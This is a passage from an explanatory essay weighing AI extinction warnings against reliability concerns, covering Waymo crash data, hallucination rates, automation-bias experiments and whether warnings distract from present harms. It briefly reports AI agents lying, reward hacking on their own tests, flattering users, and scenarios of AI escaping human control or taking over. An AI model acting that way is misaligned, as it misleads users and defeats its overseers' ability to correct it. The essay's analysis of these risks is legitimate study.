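| Soares | October 2026 | Over 50% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover, if nobody intervenes and the labs build as fast as they can |
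| Christiano | November 2026 | 1 in 3 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows down |

Hinton's April 2025 estimate comes from CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. He has given the same range for extinction and for a loss of control, although people could lose control without dying out. Christiano's coin flip assumes that nobody intervenes, so it doesn't contradict his 15%. Hinton's alarm in November was also a reaction to Christiano's forecast, so it adds little independent evidence. None of these figures is a measurement, and Hinton had said in August that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years.

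Hinton and Bengio also warn of less extreme harms. Hinton compared the summer's incidents with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and he thinks AI may cause a major incident this year or next, such as a temporary failure of financial or energy systems (Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*). In The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio called the destruction of humanity an extreme case but said a banking shutdown would still be "very, very serious". Reliability critics also fear such failures, but they would expect a blunder to cause them.

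### Unreliability as an early form of the control problem

Many advocates see today's unreliability as part of the same problem. Bengio's September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, places the year's incidents in a longer history of AI systems behaving in unintended ways, with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a milder example. A chatbot that flatters a user and an agent that hacks its own test both do what earned approval or reward in training, which isn't quite what anyone wanted. The advocates think that if developers can't get a chatbot to correct a user's mistake, they have little reason to expect a much more capable system to obey them.

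Not every error fits this account. The insurance program that can't read handwriting isn't pursuing a wrong goal, and better training data might fix it. Bengio and colleagues list reliability failures and loss of control as separate risks under malfunctions. The reliability failures they describe include hallucinations, basic reasoning errors, trouble with unfamiliar cases, misuse of tools, and groups of agents that work badly together. They found that many of these had become less likely over the previous year and that companies had deployed AI much more widely as a result. But they also concluded that "no combination of methods ensures the high reliability required in critical domains", and that failures are more dangerous with agents because people have fewer chances to step in.

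Their account of loss of control has a lot in common with the reliability critics' argument. For control to fail, an AI system needs the ability to undermine it, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting is very close to delegated authority, since it depends on how critical the system's surroundings are, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. In a footnote, they also describe a "passive" loss of control, a society-wide form of overtrust in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many important decisions. The agreement is perhaps less surprising because Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan and Hinton were both senior advisers.

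Bengio's proposed remedy could help with both problems. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI, which would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definitive answer, Fortune (2025) reported. It would also act as a guardrail on AI agents. Accurate probabilities would help users decide whether to trust an answer and help operators decide whether to block an agent's next action. But Christiano expects that fixing today's reward hacking will help only for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

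### The reliability critics' answer

The critics reply that the advocates are weighing a forecast against harm that has already happened. Michigan's MIDAS system was not superintelligent, yet it falsely accused people of fraud. The worst scenarios usually depend on AI speeding up its own development, but Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Hospitals, banks and armies are already giving AI authority, and they could decide today to give it less.

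According to Common Dreams, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of it coming and that the danger was the people who control the technology. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who shared a stage with Hinton in August, asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'*.

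The uncertainty is a good reason to doubt Soares's figure of over 50%, but it doesn't justify confidence that nothing will happen. Mitchell's "many decades, if not centuries" was also a forecast, and AI can now do many of the things the critics said it couldn't. Their point about authority is stronger, because limiting what AI systems can access would reduce both dangers, at least until a system is capable enough to get access that nobody gave it.

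Halting the growth of AI's capability would still leave much of the danger from unreliable AI. Soares wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI and encourage specialized uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Marcus named medicine and driving as the two fields where unreliable AI is most dangerous.

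## The case that imperfect AI is still worth deploying

Marcus worries about driving, but defenders of imperfect AI also find their best evidence there. Some defenders say critics should compare AI with the people it would replace, who also make mistakes, rather than with perfection. Narayanan and Kapoor think the warning is exaggerated because they expect institutions to demand proof before trusting AI with anything safety-critical, which should slow the spread of the most dangerous uses.

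### Comparing AI with the people it would replace

Whether to use a system depends on how its errors compare with those of the alternative. If clerks get 5% of decisions wrong, a program gets 3% wrong, and the two kinds of error are equally serious and equally easy to correct, an office that refuses the program is choosing to make more errors. In a statement carried in the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Defenders of AI make a similar argument about medicine, where some trials have found that it helps patients, and about war, where they claim it would reduce civilian deaths.

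Supporters of deployment also argue that waiting for better AI can cause harm. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cites a RAND Corporation study that compared deploying a system slightly safer than people with waiting years for a much safer one. In the study, deploying early prevented more harm.

Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year. Today's system would prevent 10 of them, and a system available in ten years would prevent 90. Using today's system would save 100 lives over the decade. But if its crashes cause a backlash that delays the better system, each year of delay would mean 80 more deaths, so a 15-month delay would cancel the gain. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who accepts the comparison with human drivers might still be cautious about deploying early.

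### Waymo's record

Waymo's taxis are the best-measured case because federal rules oblige the company to report crashes and it chooses to publish its mileage. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

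| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts ignore who was at fault.

The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so the company also raises the human figure for injuries to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

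Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reports its own study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, practically the same as Waymo's own figure. The results varied a lot by city, with rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

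Some critics say the average human driver is too low a bar, because the average includes distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles, still under peer review, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. No equally good comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But a city deciding whether to allow the taxis should compare them with all the drivers on its roads, including those who drive drunk.

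In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's taxis tripled last year as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The city should have fewer crashes overall if the taxis replace trips that people would have driven themselves, but it may not if they replace bus rides.

### What the averages leave out

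Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. American drivers have somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over that distance. The company's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its taxis have recently had some of their most worrying failures.

Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 taxis after some drove into construction zones in April and May 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It made corrections, but three taxis later entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and in November another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11, California barred the taxis from all its freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo had also changed its software in late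 2025 to stop taxis from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations regulators are now examining came after the change, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the freeway construction zones, so those incidents don't add to its injury rate. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae. His criticism is fair because injury counts omit near misses, such as a road crew jumping out of the way in time.

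Even a good safety record leaves room for rare disasters, but their maximum likely rate can be estimated. Suppose no taxi has ever driven into a crowd. Zero such events in 271 million miles rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 90 million miles. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so such a disaster could still happen about twice a year. But the taxis would also avoid about 40 serious crashes a year at that mileage. At two disasters a year, each would have to be as bad as 20 serious crashes to cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore fairly weak against Waymo on city streets and much stronger against a system that is only slightly better than people.

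The critics also point out that copies of one system share the same flaws. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls Waymo announced in November cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. If humans drove those cars and 1% of them panicked and stopped in a power outage, about 45 stopped cars would be scattered around the city. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared software can't handle a power outage at all. The average is still about 45, but either no cars stop or all 4,488 stop at once and ambulances can't get through. Waymo's taxis have in fact shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

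Shared software also lets one good fix improve every car, which is impossible with a city's human drivers. By November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall, Waymo had already updated how its taxis respond to police directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But a fix can also fall short across a whole fleet, as the school-bus case shows.

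Waymo's success is weak evidence about other kinds of AI. Its taxis drive on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted, and they can get remote help from a person. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other driverless-car companies because they don't publish their mileage. Someone who defends a chatbot by comparing it with people needs the error rates of both on the same work.

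### Whether the errors are going away

The critics' warning would matter less if the errors were disappearing, and Waymo's record has improved. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) describes a neurosurgeon's analysis of nearly 100 million miles, which found 91% fewer serious crashes than with human drivers. The figure is now 95%.

For language models the answer depends heavily on what counts as the error rate. OpenAI's 2025 results on SimpleQA give three very different rates for the same answers:

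| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions it tried to answer | 76% | 54% |
| Questions it didn't get right | 99% | 33% |

The newer model's almost threefold improvement in the first row came mostly from declining more questions. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. Declining helps anyone who might have believed a false answer, but someone else still has to find the correct one.

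The same problem affects the 4.2% hallucination rate that Voss reported for Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is a share of all questions, the model gives about four wrong answers per 100 questions. If it is a share of only the questions the model didn't get right, the model gives about two at most, since it got at least 45% right. Either rate would be very good, but neither would show that the model is ready for a particular job, because a job requires more than recalling facts.

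Late-2026 models look less impressive when they answer the same financial questions five times or do real work, as in Hong's trial. Together with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, this suggests that models are getting much better at avoiding made-up facts but only somewhat better at doing a whole job correctly every time. Of these results, only Hong's compares the model with a person who would otherwise do the work.

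### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a reason for calm even if AI's errors persist. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, then companies build products with it, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Wide use may also require new laws and reorganized workplaces, so rapid progress in methods is weak evidence that adoption will be fast. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

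Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical work to change even more slowly than other work, because it is hard to test a complicated model under every condition in which it will be used. In earlier research, they examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also think regulators can add limits when new dangers appear. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers that pause trading.

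Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended the view and are expanding it into a book planned for 2027. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

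Waymo's history fits their account reasonably well. The project started in 2009 and opened to the public in 2020, and California won't let its taxis back on freeways until Waymo shows that it has stopped them from driving into construction zones. But the state imposed the full ban only after this had happened repeatedly, so it demanded that proof after it had already allowed the taxis on freeways.

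### Institutions that adopt first

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports the critics. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could partly rely on a doctor's earlier diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why caution is necessary. It also shows hospitals used the tool on patients without adequate proof that it worked.

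The finding about old statistical methods has the same weakness. It shows that institutions were slow to adopt modern AI, but they had already let simpler software shape decisions about crime and child welfare. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused thousands of people of fraud without using a modern language model. The critics' argument depends on how quickly institutions delegate authority, and they can do that with very old technology.

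Adoption of newer AI isn't always slow either. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton said that people should stop training them. The magazine cites this in support of Narayanan and Kapoor, and it does suggest that AI can spread through a profession without replacing the people in it. But 250 models at a leading hospital is not slow adoption, and the Pentagon has moved quickly too.

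The two defenses of imperfect AI also conflict. If driverless taxis prevent most serious crashes, each year that institutions delay them leaves people needlessly injured. But if institutional caution keeps bad systems away from patients and defendants, urging institutions to hurry removes the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on. A defender can consistently support quick deployment where the evidence is as good as Waymo's for city streets, and delay elsewhere. Many reliability critics could accept that rule, though they would apply it to far more of the systems already in use.

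## Whether extinction warnings help unreliable AI spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be cautious with AI, but Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think warnings of extinction make institutions less cautious by making error-prone software seem far more powerful than it is. If they are right, people who warn about catastrophic risk are helping to cause the harm that reliability critics fear.

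### The case that the concerns are rivals

Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, reviewed by Guillaud (2025) in *IA, la grande escroquerie*, calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. Calculators are much better than people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. The shared name makes very different programs look like one intelligent technology. Bender and Hanna think this makes people more willing to accept automation, for example in welfare offices, whatever its consequences.

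A warning that AI could kill everyone would strengthen the impression that AI is capable. A welfare manager who has heard that AI may soon outsmart humanity might not suspect that the AI product they are offered can't read a payslip.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. Gebru thinks talk of all-powerful AI also shifts responsibility away from companies. She objects that once people describe AI as an agent in its own right, "we are asking the machine to be ethical", according to She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that the companies' alarms fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

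The critics also think journalists defer to the wrong experts. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes a BBC interview in September 2026 in which Hinton said it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The magazine argues that journalists defer both to people who promote AI and to people who fear it because both groups say it is powerful, while skeptics get little attention.

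Politicians can be just as receptive to extinction warnings. In December 2025, Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accused Senator Bernie Sanders of falling for "Doomer Gloom" after he wrote about the existential dangers of AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) later criticized a panel Sanders hosted with Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and warns that AI threatens humanity's survival.

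### Marcus's "own goal"

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up. By announcing that language models would soon change the world, he wrote, they gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology. Governments then began using unreliable AI in war, where its mistakes could kill thousands or even millions of people.

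Marcus's example is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted letting the government use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. He thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

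Marcus's target is narrower than Bender's. He objects to the claim that AGI is close, but thinks society should work much harder on AI safety even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away. The timeline matters because a warning about AI in 2045 does little to advertise today's chatbots, while a warning that AI may take over within three years makes them seem almost that powerful already.

He also thinks the forecasts were wrong. In a 2025 draft quoted in his essay, he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work. That view is hard to maintain now that GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. But his argument about publicity doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong, because a true warning can also make a technology look worth having.

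Together, these critics make three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms.
- They advertise AI as powerful, so people trust it more.
- They push governments to adopt it faster.

### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

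The researchers divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In the June experiment, they rated all three.

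If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings than the group that read nothing. The differences were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
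| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only one of the seven ratings fell. Its adjusted p was just above that cutoff, and the drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. Even after reading about extinction, participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

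This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured concern, and the critics also worry about time and money. A senator who rates both dangers 9 out of 10 still has to choose between them if she has only one two-hour hearing. The participants also read only five headlines, while the critics complain about years of news coverage.

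Politicians have responded differently to the extinction warnings. Sanders took them up, but a committee of the UK House of Lords did not. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

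Extinction warnings may not hold people's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, concluded that such messages had not produced sustained mobilization. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Their conclusion dates from November 2025, before the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that set off weeks of political debate in September 2026. It may need revising, although weeks of debate are not yet sustained mobilization.

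### Do the warnings make people trust AI more?

Hoes and Gilardi's results support part of the advertising claim. Extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. On a ten-point scale, the increase in June was 0.31 points, not significant after adjustment. So the warnings probably make AI seem somewhat more powerful, at least as a source of catastrophe.

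But people can think AI is powerful without thinking it is reliable. Someone could believe that AI might one day kill everyone and still refuse to follow its medical advice. The question about capability also covered how likely AI was to cause the harm, so a higher score might reflect fear rather than admiration. The May experiment included more relevant questions, about AI's power and participants' feelings toward it, but the article doesn't report the answers or any measure of trust.

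Warnings could still increase sales without increasing trust. A company director who expects AI to transform the world may buy it for fear of falling behind competitors, even if they doubt its accuracy. Investors may respond similarly. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026) points out that OpenAI expects heavy losses before it reaches AGI and profitability, so it needs people to believe that AGI is coming. But the same op-ed mentions that stock prices fell amid the September warnings, which counts against the idea that such warnings work as advertising. Investors might have feared regulation, though, and one episode is weak evidence of the long-term effect.

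Some critics go further and suggest that the warnings are deliberate marketing. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. The strongest evidence for this is that executives such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI warn of disaster and keep releasing products. But they might sincerely fear AI and think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a competitor. Marketing is also a poor explanation for the warnings from Coxon and Hinton, who spoke out after leaving AI companies. Their warnings could still help sales, even if they don't intend that.

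### Do the warnings make governments adopt AI faster?

Marcus asserts that the warnings sped up government adoption, but he doesn't measure the effect. He is right to say only "perhaps" about Hegseth, because the dispute with Anthropic has several possible explanations. The dispute is even slight evidence against Marcus's claim, since Amodei, one of the best-known executives who warn of catastrophe, refused the Pentagon's terms.

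The US government gives a different reason for hurrying. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece very hostile to the president, collects the administration's statements. David Sacks, who coordinated the administration's 2025 AI plan, said the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed the dangers as things that would never happen. Since the administration dismisses the warnings, it is not clear that they are making it hurry.

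Marcus could reply that officials believed AI would be enormously powerful but ignored the warning about losing control of it. This is plausible, but officials could also have got the idea of AI's power from the companies' salespeople, from trying the products or from watching China. Tegmark, whom Marcus criticizes in his essay, called an AGI race "a suicide race" when a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for general AI in late 2024.

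Bender and Hanna have themselves pointed to a different cause. In *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a February 2026 episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they discussed a "lethal love affair" between the US military and AI boosters. The boosters' promise that AI will work is a much more direct reason to buy it than a warning that it might kill everyone.

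Warnings can also lead politicians to demand restraint. In November 2026, after Meta's AI chief wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither the pause nor the ban was law, so the warnings could still be encouraging adoption more than restraining it. Even so, the claim that extinction warnings help unreliable AI spread has the weakest evidence of the three.

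### Why the concerns may be complementary

Some people on both sides have treated the concerns as separate. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious", according to Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Marcus, by contrast, wrote that year that present and future risks were "not an either/or situation". He told the Taipei Times (2023) that he wasn't very concerned about extinction, but worried that companies were building AI "that we don't have very good control over". Gilardi also thinks the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

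Marcus's positions in 2023 and 2026 are consistent, because someone can think both dangers deserve attention and still think exaggerated forecasts about one of them do harm. Marcus also worries that false alarms now will make people ignore a real warning later.

The two warnings overlap most clearly in their remedies. Marcus thinks the danger of mediocre AI depends partly on how much access it has to the world, and an AI would also need access to escape human control. If a power company refuses to let an AI agent operate its switches, the agent can't cause a blackout by mistake, and it would have to find another way in to cause one on purpose.

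Other remedies help with only one danger. Checking a welfare program for false accusations does not help stop a superintelligence, and someone who has wrongly lost their benefits gains nothing from tests of whether a chatbot can help make a biological weapon. Making agents more reliable would reduce everyday errors but could make a hostile agent more dangerous. People who think the concerns are complementary therefore need to say which remedies they mean.

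### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the harms Gebru studies could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls this accumulative risk, and contrasts it with the usual picture, which she calls decisive risk, where a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster.

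Her example is an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot, while AI errors that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

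Connections between systems can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose a country can survive the failure of its power grid, banks or communications, but not all three in the same year. If each has a 1% chance of failing that year and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Now suppose a grid failure has a 50% chance of bringing down the banks, and the two failures together have a 50% chance of bringing down communications. The chance of losing all three in that order alone is 0.25%, or 2,500 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a regulator could approve each system separately and still miss most of the danger.

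One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a crisis could spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from the worst disruption of the pandemic. She also accepts that researchers still need ways to tell when smaller harms are approaching a dangerous threshold. Until they have these, accumulative risk is a reasonable hypothesis that is very hard to test, and the same is largely true of a sudden takeover.

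Her account only partly supports the reliability critics. In her scenario, AI errors make the collapse worse, but much of the damage comes from AI that works well, for example by producing persuasive propaganda or carrying out effective surveillance.

### War without superintelligence

Accidental war connects the two concerns more directly, because a machine's mistake could kill millions of people without superintelligence or decades of decline. In *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, Hayes (2026) cites a false AI-produced report about a Chinese ship, which people believed and which nearly led to US military action. Hayes stresses that this happened without the machine wanting anything.

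More accurate AI wouldn't remove this danger completely. *Brookings' How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when US military doctrine favored destroying the Soviet weapons in Cuba before they became operational. President Kennedy, who had seen combat and had watched his own officials bungle an invasion of Cuba the year before, decided against attacking. An AI that applied the doctrine perfectly might have recommended the attack.

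Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the AI industry, holds both concerns. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) discusses that near miss and the Hugging Face intrusion as part of the same dire situation and wants the AI companies shut down. Torres also thinks that even a "safe" superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction. Bender would presumably welcome the call to shut the companies down but not the talk of superintelligence, which she thinks gives them too much credit.

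### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the distraction claim by counting what legislatures, newspapers and funders devoted their time and money to, starting with the surge of warnings in September 2026. If hearings and investigations into present harms fell afterwards, and fell most where extinction received the most attention, the critics would have a much stronger case than they have from the surveys. If hearings on present harms and on extinction both increased, that would suggest that attention to one need not reduce attention to the other.

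An experiment could test the advertising claim by measuring what people do. Participants would read extinction warnings, ordinary AI advertisements or nothing about AI, and then solve problems with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. If the warnings increase overtrust, people who read them should follow the wrong advice more often. If 40% of people normally follow it, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 45%. Those groups would be only slightly larger than the ones in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment.

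Government adoption is harder to study because no one can observe what officials would have done without the warnings. Procurement records and internal memos could show why officials wanted AI and whom they listened to. For Marcus to be right about Hegseth, the Pentagon's files would have to show that predictions of imminent AGI from people who feared it influenced the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic. If the only reasons in the files are China and the companies' own promises, Marcus is wrong to blame the people who gave the warnings.

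## Whether people notice when AI is wrong

AI's mistakes do much less harm if someone catches them. In the earlier example of an office that bought a better system, more errors got through because the reviewers became careless. The figures in that example were invented, but psychologists have been measuring the real effect since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and now with chatbots.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error: errors of commission, where people follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An office that checks every alert guards only against errors of commission, because nobody checks the cases without an alert.

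### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computerized aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

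The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It didn't announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

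The aid still raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If a mistake on those 12 events had done twice as much damage as a mistake on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid, despite the higher average score.

Skitka also tested some safeguards on 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or showing the word "Verify" next to each one. Teaching students about automation bias did help. Those who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

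### Doctors who get wrong advice

Students in a simulator have little at stake and little experience, so experiments on professionals are more informative. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

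| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labeled images wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these percentages to real clinics, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and no patient's health depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right without one.

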